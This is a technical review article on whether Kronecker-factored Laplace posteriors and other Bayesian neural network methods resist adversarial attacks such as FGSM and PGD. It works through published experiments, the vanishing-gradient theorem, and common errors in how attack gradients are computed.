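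With a positive prior precision, KFAC gives every direction some variance, and its error lies in how it distributes that variance. Fifen and colleagues extend their criticism to diagonal and Kronecker-factored approximations, which they say give zero variance to the directions they discard, but that is true of a truncated inverse, not of KFAC. Their result also concerns how closely an approximation matches the exact Laplace posterior, not the true posterior.

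A second method from 2026, by Rodemann and colleagues, estimates uncertainty without a weight posterior. It adds the network's own prediction for a new input to the training set, refits the network, and measures how much the fit and the curvature change. A large change signals an uncertain prediction. Because refitting for every input takes a lot of compute, they also offer a version that keeps the original weights and updates only the likelihood and the curvature. KFAC is one option for the curvature.

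They report better calibration than the classical Laplace approximation across a range of regression tasks. Results were more mixed on their simulated example, a sine curve whose noise varies with the input. Classical Laplace gave intervals that were too wide, the refitting version was unstable and depended on the curvature approximation, and the version needing less computation was too confident in its widest intervals. A flexible form of variational inference came closest to the stated coverage. These results are all for regression, so they are only indirect evidence about the classifiers that adversarial attacks usually target.

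### Language models and object detectors

The 2021 comparison used DistilBERT, a small language model, for two of its five real-world data sets, fine-tuning it to recognise toxic comments or to judge product reviews. The Laplace approximation covered only the final layer. Larger language models often use *low-rank adapters* for fine-tuning. These keep the original weight matrix fixed and add a learned correction $PQ$, where $P$ is tall and narrow and $Q$ is short and wide. A posterior over $P$ and $Q$ covers far fewer weights than one over the full matrix.

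Kronecker factoring benefits less from this than one might expect. For a $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ matrix and an adapter of rank 8, $P$ and $Q$ have 65,536 weights between them. But $Q$ takes 4,096 inputs and $P$ produces 4,096 outputs, so each needs one factor of $4{,}096\times4{,}096$. Unless one compresses these two large factors, the factors have 33.6 million entries in total, about as many as KFAC would need for the original matrix. The posterior also leaves out all uncertainty about the fixed weights, as a last-layer approximation does.

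*Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) applies a KFAC posterior to object detectors, which locate and label objects in an image. It treats the Gauss-Newton matrix as equivalent to the empirical Fisher and computes the curvature from gradients at the true training labels. If the detector fits its training images well, this could make the posterior much wider than the Gauss-Newton curvature would, as in the earlier logistic example.

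## What was measured when networks with this posterior were attacked?

In the abstract of their 2018 paper, Ritter and colleagues describe KF-Laplace as "more robust to simple adversarial attacks" than dropout and a diagonal Laplace approximation. The abstract gives no accuracy or entropy figures and omits the data set, network, attacks and step sizes, so on its own it supports only a weak conclusion.

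A network that classifies 30% of attacked images correctly is "more robust" than one that classifies 10% correctly, but it still misclassifies most of them. The phrase could also mean either higher accuracy on attacked images or higher uncertainty about them, and the word "simple" limits the claim further.

### Two experiments from 2017

In two papers from the previous year, researchers tested Bayesian networks by attacking each one with FGSM at increasing strength and plotting its accuracy and predictive entropy.

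Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, expected some attacks to push images away from natural ones and into regions where a Bayesian network should be uncertain. They used MNIST and fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Each prediction averaged ten dropout passes. The baseline was an ordinary network with the same architecture.

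The dropout networks differed in a training setting, $\alpha$, that controls how the loss combines several passes. With $\alpha=0$ the loss averages the log probabilities of the true label across passes, and with $\alpha=1$ it takes the log of the average probability. If two passes give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 1.20 with $\alpha=0$ and 0.69 with $\alpha=1$, the same as if both passes had given 0.5. Apart from the regulariser, training with $\alpha=1$ therefore does not penalise disagreement between passes, which allows more uncertainty.

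Their untargeted attack was a variant of FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\max_y\log p(y\mid x)\big).$$

The attack lowers the probability of whichever class the network currently predicts, whereas standard FGSM raises the loss on the true label. Li and Gal varied $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.5. The dropout networks were significantly more accurate under attack than the ordinary network, especially with $\alpha=1$. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, the ordinary network confidently gave the wrong label to an image that still looked like a 7. The dropout networks also made mistakes, but their predictions had high entropy, which kept rising with the strength of the attack.

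Part of that rise follows from the attack's objective, because lowering the probability of the predicted class usually raises the entropy, at least until another class becomes the most probable. The objective does not reward confidence in a wrong class, so the ordinary network's confident errors are a side effect of taking one large step. The experiment shows that the dropout networks avoided this side effect better, but an attacker who wants confident errors would optimise for them directly.

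The strongest setting, $\varepsilon=0.5$, lets the attack change each pixel by up to 0.5. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so this is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey. No classifier could then do better than always guessing the most common digit, which is right about 11% of the time. Any accuracy above that means that FGSM is too weak to find a perturbation that exists.

Li and Gal also ran a targeted attack to make the network classify all nonzero digits as 0. Each step changed every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raised the probability of class 0, so 40 steps could change a pixel by up to 0.4. The ordinary network confidently classified an altered 7 as a 0. The dropout networks resisted better and were still fairly uncertain after 40 steps. When they did become confident, the altered image looked like a 0.

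This last observation is more encouraging than the entropy curve, because classifying an image as a 0 is hardly a mistake if people would also see a 0. But it comes from looking at example images from one attack. Li and Gal call their results initial and say that much more research is needed.

Louizos and Welling (2017), in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, found a sharper split between accuracy and uncertainty. Their method learns a posterior with a more complicated shape than a Gaussian. They compared it with weight decay, dropout and two simpler variational posteriors, using a small convolutional network and 100 posterior samples per prediction. They left deep ensembles out of the attack test because they had trained the ensembles on adversarial examples.

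All the methods had error rates below 1% on unaltered MNIST digits. Under FGSM, dropout had the best accuracy overall, but it still gave its predicted class an average probability above 0.7. The accuracy of the Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation fell almost immediately to near chance, while its predictive entropy rose almost to the maximum. A system that rejects uncertain inputs could have used those predictions safely against this attack, although the network's robust accuracy was very poor.

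The dropout results also differ between the two papers, with Li and Gal's networks very uncertain under attack and Louizos and Welling's overconfident. The papers used different architectures and numbers of samples, so knowing which method was used is evidently not enough to predict how a network will respond.

The favourable result did not hold on colour photographs either. When Louizos and Welling repeated the test on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, every method was overconfident under attack. They suggest the images' higher dimension may be responsible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, compared with 784 for an MNIST image, so in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example the same change per value would move the score almost four times as far. Whatever the cause, a rise in entropy on MNIST is poor evidence that entropy will rise on photographs.

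### Which gradient does the attacker follow?

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) formulates FGSM as an attack on the predictive distribution, so the attacker also has to average over the posterior. An attacker can instead use the gradient from a single draw of the weights, which takes less computation but is less reliable. Li and Gal's formula contains the prediction $p(y\mid x)$, but their description of the attack does not specify whether the gradient passed through all ten dropout samples or only one.

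The difference can be large because FGSM uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Suppose one pixel's gradient has a Gaussian distribution across the posterior, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. A single draw has the wrong sign 31% of the time. The average of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.2 and almost never has the wrong sign. An attack with one draw would therefore push nearly a third of such pixels the wrong way, making the network look more robust than it is.

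Drawing one new set of weights at every PGD step has the same weakness. *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness* (2021) calls the results of this approach suboptimal and uses the average gradient instead. Its attack starts from random points within the permitted range because the average gradient may vanish at the original image. As a check, the paper also runs ordinary PGD on the network at the posterior mean.

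A transfer attack is especially easy to run against KF-Laplace because the posterior mean is the MAP network. The attacker can generate perturbations on the MAP network without sampling noise, then test them on the averaged prediction. If the posterior is narrow, the two will behave similarly and many of the perturbations should carry over. A test of KF-Laplace that omits this attack leaves out one of the easiest attacks available to a white-box attacker.

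*Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) gave the attacker less information, in a setting similar to Li and Gal's. One fully connected network generated the FGSM images, and the tested networks had the same architecture but different training methods. The attack did not use the tested networks' gradients, so the experiment measured how well perturbations transfer between networks. Against weak attacks, a method with momentum was clearly more accurate than its counterpart without it, but the accuracy of both fell to similar levels as the attack grew stronger. An advantage at one perturbation size can evidently disappear at another, so a claim of greater robustness should include the size.

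### Antorán's code and later tests

Anyone can now run a similar experiment on KF-Laplace with Javier Antorán's *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), a public collection of code that also includes dropout, variational methods, sampling methods and an ensemble of MAP networks. Its KF-Laplace program trains a MAP network on MNIST and then computes the Kronecker factors. It saves the factors before scaling or inverting them, so a user can change the prior precision without recomputing the curvature.

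The collection also includes an experiment that feeds FGSM images to several networks and plots total uncertainty and its two parts, expected entropy and mutual information. The experiment does not measure robust accuracy. Antorán's documentation does not list the methods in the attack plot, and its table of ordinary MNIST results covers nine methods but not KF-Laplace. The collection makes it easy to run this test on KF-Laplace, but it does not document a result.

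A fair comparison depends on being able to vary the prior precision with little computation. In *Estimating Model Uncertainty of Neural Networks in Sparse Information Form*, Lee, Humt and colleagues (2020) found Laplace methods so sensitive to their settings that they searched 300 configurations for each method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they tried 100 random configurations per method, and the diagonal approximation then performed about as well as KFAC. Although these experiments used unattacked data, they suggest that if KFAC outperforms a diagonal posterior under attack, part of the advantage could come from tuning. To separate the effect of tuning from that of the approximation, a study would have to tune both methods equally well and report results for a range of prior precisions.

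No known later work tests a KF-Laplace posterior under PGD, AutoAttack (a standard combination of strong attacks), or attacks on the network's uncertainty. Feng and colleagues used PGD and attacks on uncertainty, but none of their four Bayesian methods was a Laplace approximation. *S2O* (2026) uses Kronecker-factored Laplace curvature during adversarial training, rather than adding a posterior to an already trained network.

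FGSM curves are still used. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports the accuracy of an ordinary network, a Bayesian network, an ensemble and a model that predicts sets of classes, with $\varepsilon$ ranging from 0 to 0.05 on MNIST. It also includes PGD, which tests whether the accuracy holds under a more careful search for adversarial inputs.

### What an entropy curve can and cannot show

Accuracy under FGSM is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a low value proves that a network is vulnerable. An entropy curve can show that uncertainty rises, on average, along the path of one attack, which is useful if the system will face only that attack.

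Average entropy can hide confident errors. Suppose 90% of attacked digits have an entropy of 2.2 and the other 10% have an entropy of 0.1, where the maximum for ten classes is about 2.3. The average is 1.99, yet the network is confident about one image in ten. If those images are misclassified, a system that rejects uncertain images will accept them. Separate curves for accuracy and average entropy cannot rule this out. Accuracy on the images that remain after the system rejects the uncertain ones is a more direct measure.

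An entropy curve also provides no information about perturbations that the attack never tried. For example, let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the changes to two pixels, measured as multiples of $\varepsilon$, so that each lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the averaged prediction gives the true class a probability of $\sigma(z)$, with

$$z=2-0.9(u_1+u_2)-4\max(u_1-u_2-0.5,\;0).$$

The original image has $z=2$, so the true class has a probability of 88%. The last term is zero there and has no effect on the gradient, so FGSM increases both pixels equally and the term stays at zero along the whole path. At $(1,1)$ the probability of the true class has fallen to 55%, and the entropy has risen steadily from 0.53 to 0.99 bits. The network does very well on this test because it keeps the right label and becomes less certain as the attack grows stronger.

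But at $(1,-1)$, an equally large perturbation, $z$ is −4, and the network gives the wrong class a probability of 98%, with an entropy of only 0.13 bits. PGD from the original image also misses this point, because it follows the same diagonal as FGSM. PGD from a random point in the permitted square finds the error 28% of the time, and with ten random starts it does so 96% of the time. The example is artificial, but a ReLU unit that is inactive near the original image can cause gradient attacks to miss an error in this way.

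Showing that no perturbation of a given size works requires a bound over the whole region around an image. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2019) bounds the difference between the highest and lowest probability that a Gaussian process classifier gives to a class in that region, without relying on an attack to find the worst point. Gaussian process classifiers place a probability distribution directly on functions instead of on a network's weights.

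The study also compares a Laplace approximation with expectation propagation, which fits the posterior's mean and variance more globally. Expectation propagation was about five times more robust in one comparison, although the gap was smaller on a spam-detection task. Its average distance from a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference was smaller on all three data sets: 0.14 versus 1.04 for Laplace on a synthetic problem, 0.32 versus 0.52 on MNIST digits, and 0.32 versus 0.35 on spam. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (2021) also reports that expectation propagation was consistently more robust, on four data sets.

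These results suggest that errors in a Laplace posterior can make a classifier less robust, but they do not involve neural networks or Kronecker factoring. The measure also does not account for accuracy, so a classifier that gave every input a probability of one half would have a difference of zero and count as perfectly robust.

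## Should averaging over a Laplace posterior stop an attack in theory?

Too few experiments have tested attacks on KF-Laplace networks to settle whether the networks resist, so it matters a lot whether there is a theoretical reason to expect resistance. The main argument that Bayesian networks should resist is that averaging can cancel the gradient an attacker follows. Each network drawn from the posterior has its own gradient with respect to the input, and if these gradients point in opposing directions, their average is close to zero and gives the attacker no direction to move in.

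### Gradients that cancel

Carbone, Wicker and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*. They assume that the data lie on a smooth surface, the *data manifold*, within the space of all possible inputs. For example, images of digits would form a thin sheet in the space of all possible 784-pixel images.

The proof starts from a network with so many weights, and so much training data, that it reaches zero loss everywhere on the manifold. The loss is then constant along the manifold, so its gradient can only point straight off it. Now take a setting $\theta$ of the weights whose gradient at some input is $g$. A flexible enough network can also represent the same function with an added bump that is zero on the manifold and reverses the slope away from it. So there is another setting $\theta'$ that makes identical predictions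 on all possible data but has gradient $-g$. The two settings have the same likelihood. If the prior doesn't favour either, they are equally probable and their gradients cancel:

$$\mathbb E_{\theta\mid D}\big[\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta,x,y)\big]=0 .$$

The existence of a partner for every $\theta$ is not quite enough. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that all the weights with gradient $g$ must together have the same probability as all those with gradient $-g$, and that an arbitrary distribution over the weights doesn't ensure this. They proved the cancellation for infinitely wide networks whose data lie on a flat subspace. With independent Gaussian priors on the weights, such a network is a Gaussian process, and its average output is a weighted sum over the training inputs:

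$$\bar f(x)=\sum_n c_n\,k(x,x_n).$$

The kernel $k$ measures how similar two inputs are, and the coefficients $c_n$ do not depend on $x$. Suppose $k(x,x_n)=q(x^{\top}x_n)$ for some smooth function $q$, and let $u$ be a direction perpendicular to the subspace. The slope of $\bar f$ along $u$ is then

$$\sum_n c_n\,q'(x^{\top}x_n)\,u^{\top}x_n=0,$$

because every training input lies in the subspace and so $u^{\top}x_n=0$. The kernel of a wide fully connected network also depends on the lengths of $x$ and $x_n$, but this only adds terms containing $u^{\top}x$, which is zero too. The result holds for any number of training examples, in classification as well as regression.

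This version concerns the gradient of the network's output, which is more informative than the gradient of the loss. A smooth, non-negative loss has zero gradient wherever it equals zero, so an attacker gets no loss gradient from a perfectly trained network even without averaging, although adversarial examples can still be close by.

Bortolussi and colleagues checked the result on inputs along a line in two dimensions. For a network with 512 hidden units and weights sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the average slope perpendicular to the line was between 0.013 and 0.048, depending on the assumed noise, compared with 0.123 for an ordinary network. The slope along the line was above 1 in every case, since averaging should not remove the variation that the network learned from the data.

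### What a zero average leaves open

The theorem applies to the average slope at points on the manifold. Bortolussi and colleagues note that the slope's variance does not vanish, so individual sampled networks can still be vulnerable. The average prediction can also be vulnerable. Suppose the average logit at distance $r$ from the manifold is $2-50r^2$. Its slope at $r=0$ is zero, but the predicted class changes at $r=0.2$. FGSM gets no direction from the zero slope at the original image, but PGD from a random starting point does get one, because the slope there is nonzero.

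The theory supports a much stronger conclusion for the squared exponential, a common kernel: a perpendicular step off the subspace shrinks the average logit but never changes its sign, however long the step. This kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs. By Pythagoras' theorem, the step adds the same amount to the squared distance from $x$ to every $x_n$, so it multiplies every $k(x,x_n)$ by the same positive factor. The kernel of a wide ReLU network does not factor in this way, so the same conclusion doesn't follow.

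In a finite network, the average gradient is small instead of zero. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that FGSM could still succeed, because it uses only the gradient's sign. They therefore compared gradient attacks with random changes of 0.1 to every pixel. On MNIST, with weights from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, accuracy was 97.0% under PGD, 96.0% under FGSM and 85.0% under the random changes. They read this as confirmation that vanishing gradients make the attacks ineffective. But the random changes caused errors on 15% of the images, so PGD missed many adversarial perturbations, and the 97% reflects the failure of the attack more than the robustness of the network.

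The same can happen in Gaussian processes, the models for which the theorem holds most directly. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, Patanè, Blaas and colleagues computed guaranteed bounds on the predictions around four test points. They found adversarial examples near all four, but a gradient attack missed the ones near two of the points. At one of those two, the gradient pointed away from the decision boundary.

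### What a single Gaussian averages to

The theorem also requires the true posterior. Edeling and Coveney call a Laplace approximation a "local posterior estimate around one trained solution". The partner $\theta'$ that would cancel a gradient may be so far from $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ that it has almost no probability under the Gaussian.

A Gaussian has a symmetry of its own, but it cancels something else. It gives $\theta_{\text{MAP}}+\Delta$ and $\theta_{\text{MAP}}-\Delta$ the same probability. In the linearised network, the logit's input gradients at these two settings are $g+h$ and $g-h$, where $g$ is now the gradient of the MAP network's logit. Their average is $g$, so

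$$\mathbb E_\theta\big[\nabla_x f_{\text{lin}}(x,\theta)\big]=\nabla_x f(x,\theta_{\text{MAP}}).$$

Averaging removes the deviations from the MAP gradient but leaves the MAP gradient unchanged. Immer and colleagues show that the linearised network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, but the mean of this process is the MAP network's output, which need not have the form that the theorem requires.

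How much this matters depends on the gradient that training leaves behind. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied networks with one hidden layer and data on a flat subspace, the same geometry as in the theorem. They trained only the first layer's weights. The data provide no signal about the part of these weights that is perpendicular to the subspace, so it stays at its random starting value. If the inputs have $d$ dimensions, of which $\ell$ are perpendicular to the data, and $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are active, the output's perpendicular slope is very likely to be at least

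$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}} .$$

With half the units active and half the dimensions unused, this is 0.35. Under further conditions, a single perpendicular direction can flip the prediction for every input on the subspace.

Weight decay multiplies the leftover weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay strength. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, they shrink to 37% of their starting size after 20,000 steps and to less than 1% after 100,000. Melamed and colleagues found that shrinking these weights, through decay or a smaller random initialization, moved the decision boundary further from the data in directions perpendicular to the data subspace. In an MNIST experiment, a smaller initialization had almost no effect on attacks within that subspace.

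A linear classifier shows how this process affects a Laplace posterior. Suppose 400 of its inputs are zero in every training example, and their weights each have magnitude 0.05 when training stops. An image has a logit of 1.5 for its true class. An attacker changes each unused input by 0.1, against the sign of its weight, which lowers the logit by $400\times0.05\times0.1=2$. The logit is then −0.5, so the MAP prediction is wrong.

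The data don't constrain these 400 weights, so their average under the exact posterior is zero and the average logit stays at 1.5. The Laplace posterior is centered on the leftover weights, so its average logit is −0.5. If weight decay had run to convergence, the leftover weights would be zero and the MAP logit would also have stayed at 1.5. In both cases, the average logit under the Laplace posterior equals the MAP logit.

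The attack increases the logit's variance under the Gaussian posterior by $400\times0.1^2/\delta=4/\delta$, which is substantial if the prior precision $\delta$ is 1 and negligible if it is 100. This extra variance cannot correct the label, but it might help to detect the attack.

### With two classes, the label never changes

Linearised prediction only divides the MAP logit by a positive number, so in two-class problems it always predicts the same class as the MAP network. Kristiadi and colleagues present this as an advantage over methods such as dropout, because adding the Gaussian cannot reduce the trained network's accuracy.

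The same result rules out any gain in robust accuracy. It holds for every input, including attacked ones, so a perturbation changes the Laplace network's label if and only if it changes the MAP network's. The two networks therefore have the same robust accuracy at every perturbation size, however that size is measured. A better curvature approximation or a different prior precision cannot change this, because both affect only the variance. An attacker doesn't need to know the posterior and can attack the MAP network instead.

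### Lower confidence in the wrong class

Averaging over the Laplace posterior can still lower the network's confidence. Suppose the positive class is correct and an attack has pushed the logit to −2. The MAP network is then wrong with 88% confidence. The Laplace network is also wrong, but with 71% confidence if the logit's variance $v$ is 10 and 84% if $v$ is 1. A system that rejects predictions below 75% confidence therefore catches the attack when $v=10$ but misses it when $v=1$.

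At a logit of −2, the confidence exceeds 75% once $v$ falls below about 5.9, so an attacker who knows the rejection rule will try to lower the variance as well as the logit. If the variance stays at 10, the attacker can still reach 75% confidence by lowering the logit to −2.44.

If $v$ were 10 for every input, the posterior would add nothing to detection, because rejecting Laplace predictions below 75% confidence would be the same as rejecting MAP predictions below 92%. The posterior helps only if attacked inputs have a higher variance than ordinary ones with similar logits and the attacker cannot prevent this.

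Write $m$ for the MAP logit and $z=m/s$ for the logit after the division, with $s=\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$. Its gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x z=\frac{\nabla_x m}{s}-\frac{\pi\,m}{16\,s^3}\,\nabla_x v .$$

The attacker wants to lower $z$. Raising the variance does this while $m$ is positive, because it weakens the correct prediction, but once $m$ is negative the attacker has to lower the variance to strengthen the wrong one. FGSM computes a single gradient at the original image, where $m$ is usually positive, so an FGSM attack on the averaged prediction tends to raise the variance. This may explain some of the rise in entropy in FGSM experiments. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can start lowering the variance as soon as the label flips.

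Under linearised prediction, a white-box attacker can calculate both parts of this gradient without sampling. For models without such a formula, *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes an attack on the whole predictive distribution. The attacker chooses a target distribution, for example 90% on a wrong class, and uses gradients estimated from posterior samples to search for an input whose averaged prediction is as close as possible to that target.

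Such an attack can fail if no point within $\varepsilon$ of the image gives a prediction that is both wrong and confident. This may happen when the changes that lower the logit also activate the network in unfamiliar ways and so raise the variance, as in the example with 400 unused inputs. But the construction of a Laplace posterior does not guarantee high variance at adversarial inputs, so each network would have to be tested.

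High variance everywhere does not solve the problem. In *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, Bekasov and Murray (2018) trained logistic regression on the squared inputs of 1,000 points to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. They then searched each sphere for the input with the highest probability of the wrong class. The reference method in this table is slice sampling, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo.

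| Method | Average probability of the true class, ordinary points | Highest probability found for the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Laplace | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Slice sampling | 0.976 | 0.558 |

The Laplace model is never confidently wrong because it is not confident about any point, so no confidence threshold could separate ordinary points from adversarial ones. Bekasov and Murray attribute this to the posterior being flat near its peak, since many steep decision boundaries fit the data equally well. With so little curvature at the peak, the Gaussian approximation is far too wide. Slice sampling shows that the true posterior is much more useful here, since its predictions are highly confident on ordinary points and nearly undecided at the worst point found.

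The figure of 0.499 also illustrates that averaging leaves the predicted label unchanged. Logistic regression is linear in its weights, so exact averaging must give the wrong class a probability above 0.5 wherever the MAP model gets the label wrong. The reported value is slightly below 0.5, presumably because of noise from averaging 1,000 samples or an imperfect search.

### More classes, or sampled weights

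With three or more classes, averaging can change the label, because a class with a slightly lower but very uncertain logit can overtake the MAP network's choice, as in the earlier three-class example. This corrects an error if the attacked image belongs to the uncertain class, but causes one if the MAP network was right. An attacker can therefore also fool the averaged prediction by raising the variance of a wrong class's logit.

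Sampled prediction can also change the label, even with two classes. Suppose 70% of the sampled networks have a logit of 1 for the true class and 30% have a logit of −3. The mean logit is −0.2, but the average probability of the true class is 53%, because the logistic function limits the influence of extreme logits. If the MAP logit is also −0.2, averaging corrects an error, but if all the signs were reversed, it would make a correct prediction wrong.

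Kronecker factoring restricts how far sampling can move the mean logit. As long as the same ReLU units stay active and the other layers are fixed, the logit is a linear function of each layer's weights, plus a constant. KFAC treats the layers as independent, so the mean of a product of weights from different layers is the product of their means. For example, in the two-weight network $w_1\max(w_2x,0)$ with a positive input, the mean of $w_1w_2x$ is the product of the two MAP weights and $x$. The sampled networks' mean logit and mean input gradient therefore equal those of the MAP network. Only weight draws that switch units on or off can change this. A narrow KF-Laplace posterior rarely produces such draws, so attacks on the MAP network should transfer well. Widening the posterior produces many more, but can also ruin accuracy on ordinary images.

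### Curvature in the weights and sensitivity to the input

A Laplace posterior depends on how the training loss curves as the weights change, whereas an attack depends on how the output changes with the input. In a logistic classifier with logit $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and predicted probability $p$, the curvature of the loss on one training example with respect to $w_2$ is $p(1-p)x_2^2$, while the slope of the logit with respect to $x_2$ is $w_2$. If $x_2$ is zero throughout the training data, the curvature is zero whether $w_2$ is 0.01 or 100. The Laplace posterior then gives $w_2$ the same variance in both cases, although the second classifier's logit is 10,000 times more sensitive to $x_2$.

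The two kinds of change do have a connection. If a network's first layer computes $Wx$, an input change $\eta$ has the same effect on that layer's output as the weight change

$$\Delta=\frac{W\eta\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2},\qquad\text{since}\qquad (W+\Delta)x=W(x+\eta).$$

If the loss stayed low under every weight change of this size, it would also stay low under the input change. But the curvature in a Laplace approximation is a sum over the training set, so it can be low overall even when the loss on one image is very sensitive. The curvature also describes only small changes around the trained weights.

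In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) prove that flatness, meaning low curvature, as measured in a network's penultimate layer, implies robustness only in a local neighbourhood. For the network to be robust beyond that neighbourhood, the loss must have high curvature away from the data manifold. In experiments, they found that adversarial examples often lie in large flat regions where the network is confidently wrong. The factor $p(1-p)$ may explain this, since it is about 0.01 at 99% confidence whether or not the prediction is correct.

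Curvature can also change while the network's function stays the same, as when the two-weight network is rescaled, and its adversarial examples then stay the same too. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) identifies this problem in a recent robustness certificate, which converts an upper bound on flatness into a distance within which no attack should succeed. Rescaling the weights can change the bound, and therefore the certified distance, without changing any prediction or the true distance.

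Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that networks trained against attacks generalised better to new attacked images when their loss was flatter in the weights. But they measured flatness using the loss on adversarial examples, which already includes the effect of changing the input, whereas a standard Laplace approximation uses the loss on unaltered training images.

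### Why do Gaussian processes show a difference?

Patanè and colleagues found Gaussian processes more robust with expectation propagation than with the Laplace approximation, meaning that the predicted probability varied less around each test point. They attribute this to expectation propagation's more global fit and regard it as support for the theory of Carbone and colleagues.

The cancellation argument does not explain the gap. Both approximations give the Gaussian process an average output of the form $\sum_n c_n k(x,x_n)$, with different coefficients. If the data lie on a flat subspace and the kernel meets the theorem's conditions, both average outputs have zero slope perpendicular to the subspace. The gap must come from something else, such as how the average output varies along the subspace or how the variance changes with the input.

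The two approximations can also disagree about the label, because they generally have different means. Expectation propagation estimates the posterior's mean, while Laplace uses its peak. This possible disagreement is an advantage over adding a Gaussian to a trained two-class network, where linearised prediction fixes the boundary before the Gaussian is added. But the comparison measured ranges of probability, not label changes. A range from 0.48 to 0.52 includes a change of label, while a much wider range from 0.55 to 0.95 does not.

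## Do Bayesian networks withstand attacks aimed at the averaged prediction?

The paper that introduced the vanishing-gradient theorem reported that a Bayesian network kept 97.0% accuracy on MNIST under PGD. When Feng and colleagues reran the test with a corrected attack, accuracy fell to 2.19%. They attribute the difference to mistakes in the original code for computing the attacker's gradient. The same mistakes are easy to make when testing a KF-Laplace network.

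### What should the attacker average?

Averaging over many posterior draws removes most of the noise in a single draw's gradient, but the attacker also has to average the right quantity. Let $p_s$ be the probability that sampled network $s$ gives to the true class, and let $\ell_s=-\log p_s$ be its loss. The Bayesian network outputs the average $\bar p$ of the $p_s$, so the attacker should raise the loss of the average, $-\log\bar p$. Several studies raised the average of the losses instead. The gradients are

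$$\nabla_x\big[-\log\bar p\,\big]=\sum_s\frac{p_s}{\sum_r p_r}\,\nabla_x\ell_s,\qquad \nabla_x\Big[\frac1S\sum_s\ell_s\Big]=\frac1S\sum_s\nabla_x\ell_s .$$

The first gradient gives the most weight to sampled networks that still favour the true class despite the attack, while the second weights all networks equally. Because a loss has no upper limit, an attacker can keep raising the average loss by making one badly wrong network even more wrong, even though this hardly changes $\bar p$.

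Suppose there are two classes and three sampled networks. Two of the networks give the true class a probability of 0.9 and the third gives it 0.001, so the average is 0.60 and the prediction is correct. Raising one pixel by one unit lowers the true class's logit by 1 in the first two networks and raises it by 1 in the third. Raising the pixel by two units lowers the averaged probability to 0.37, which makes the prediction wrong. But it also lowers the average loss from 2.37 to 2.04, because the third network improves. An attacker who maximises the average loss would therefore lower the pixel, and lowering it by two units raises the averaged probability to 0.66. More steps or a better optimiser would not help, because the attacker is maximising the wrong function.

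Vadera, Shukla and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods*, attacked the average of the networks' losses rather than the loss of their averaged prediction. They drew networks from the posterior with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that adds noise to ordinary training steps, and attacked the ensembles with FGSM and 40-step PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report "excellent robustness", which improved as they added networks. The two objectives are identical for a single network but can differ for several, so some of the improvement may come from the attack getting weaker as the ensemble grows.

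Their attack does have a useful feature. It processes one network at a time and adds up the gradients, so its memory use stays constant however large the ensemble is. The correct attack can work in the same way. The attacker keeps two running totals, one of the probabilities $p_s$ and one of their gradients $\nabla_x p_s$, and divides the second by the first at the end:

$$\nabla_x\big[-\log\bar p\,\big]=-\frac{\sum_s\nabla_x p_s}{\sum_s p_s}.$$

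### Obfuscated gradients

A gradient attack can also fail because the gradient is useless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls such gradients *obfuscated* and distinguishes three types. *Shattered* gradients are missing or wrong, for example because a step has no derivative or the computation is numerically unstable. *Stochastic* gradients vary with randomness in the defence, so a single sample gives a poor estimate. *Vanishing or exploding* gradients come from very long chains of computation.

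"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal guarantee. Seven had obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, was the stronger of the two remaining defences and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=0.031$.

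Athalye and colleagues attack randomised defences using *expectation over transformation*. The attacker samples the defence's random choices many times and follows the gradient of the average output. For a Bayesian network, this means attacking the averaged prediction.

They also list five warning signs that an evaluation has overestimated robustness:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
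- An attack that sees only the outputs succeeds more often than one that uses gradients.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger $\varepsilon$ does not increase the attack's success.

The original experiments on the vanishing-gradient theorem showed two of these signs, since both FGSM and random changes did more damage than PGD.

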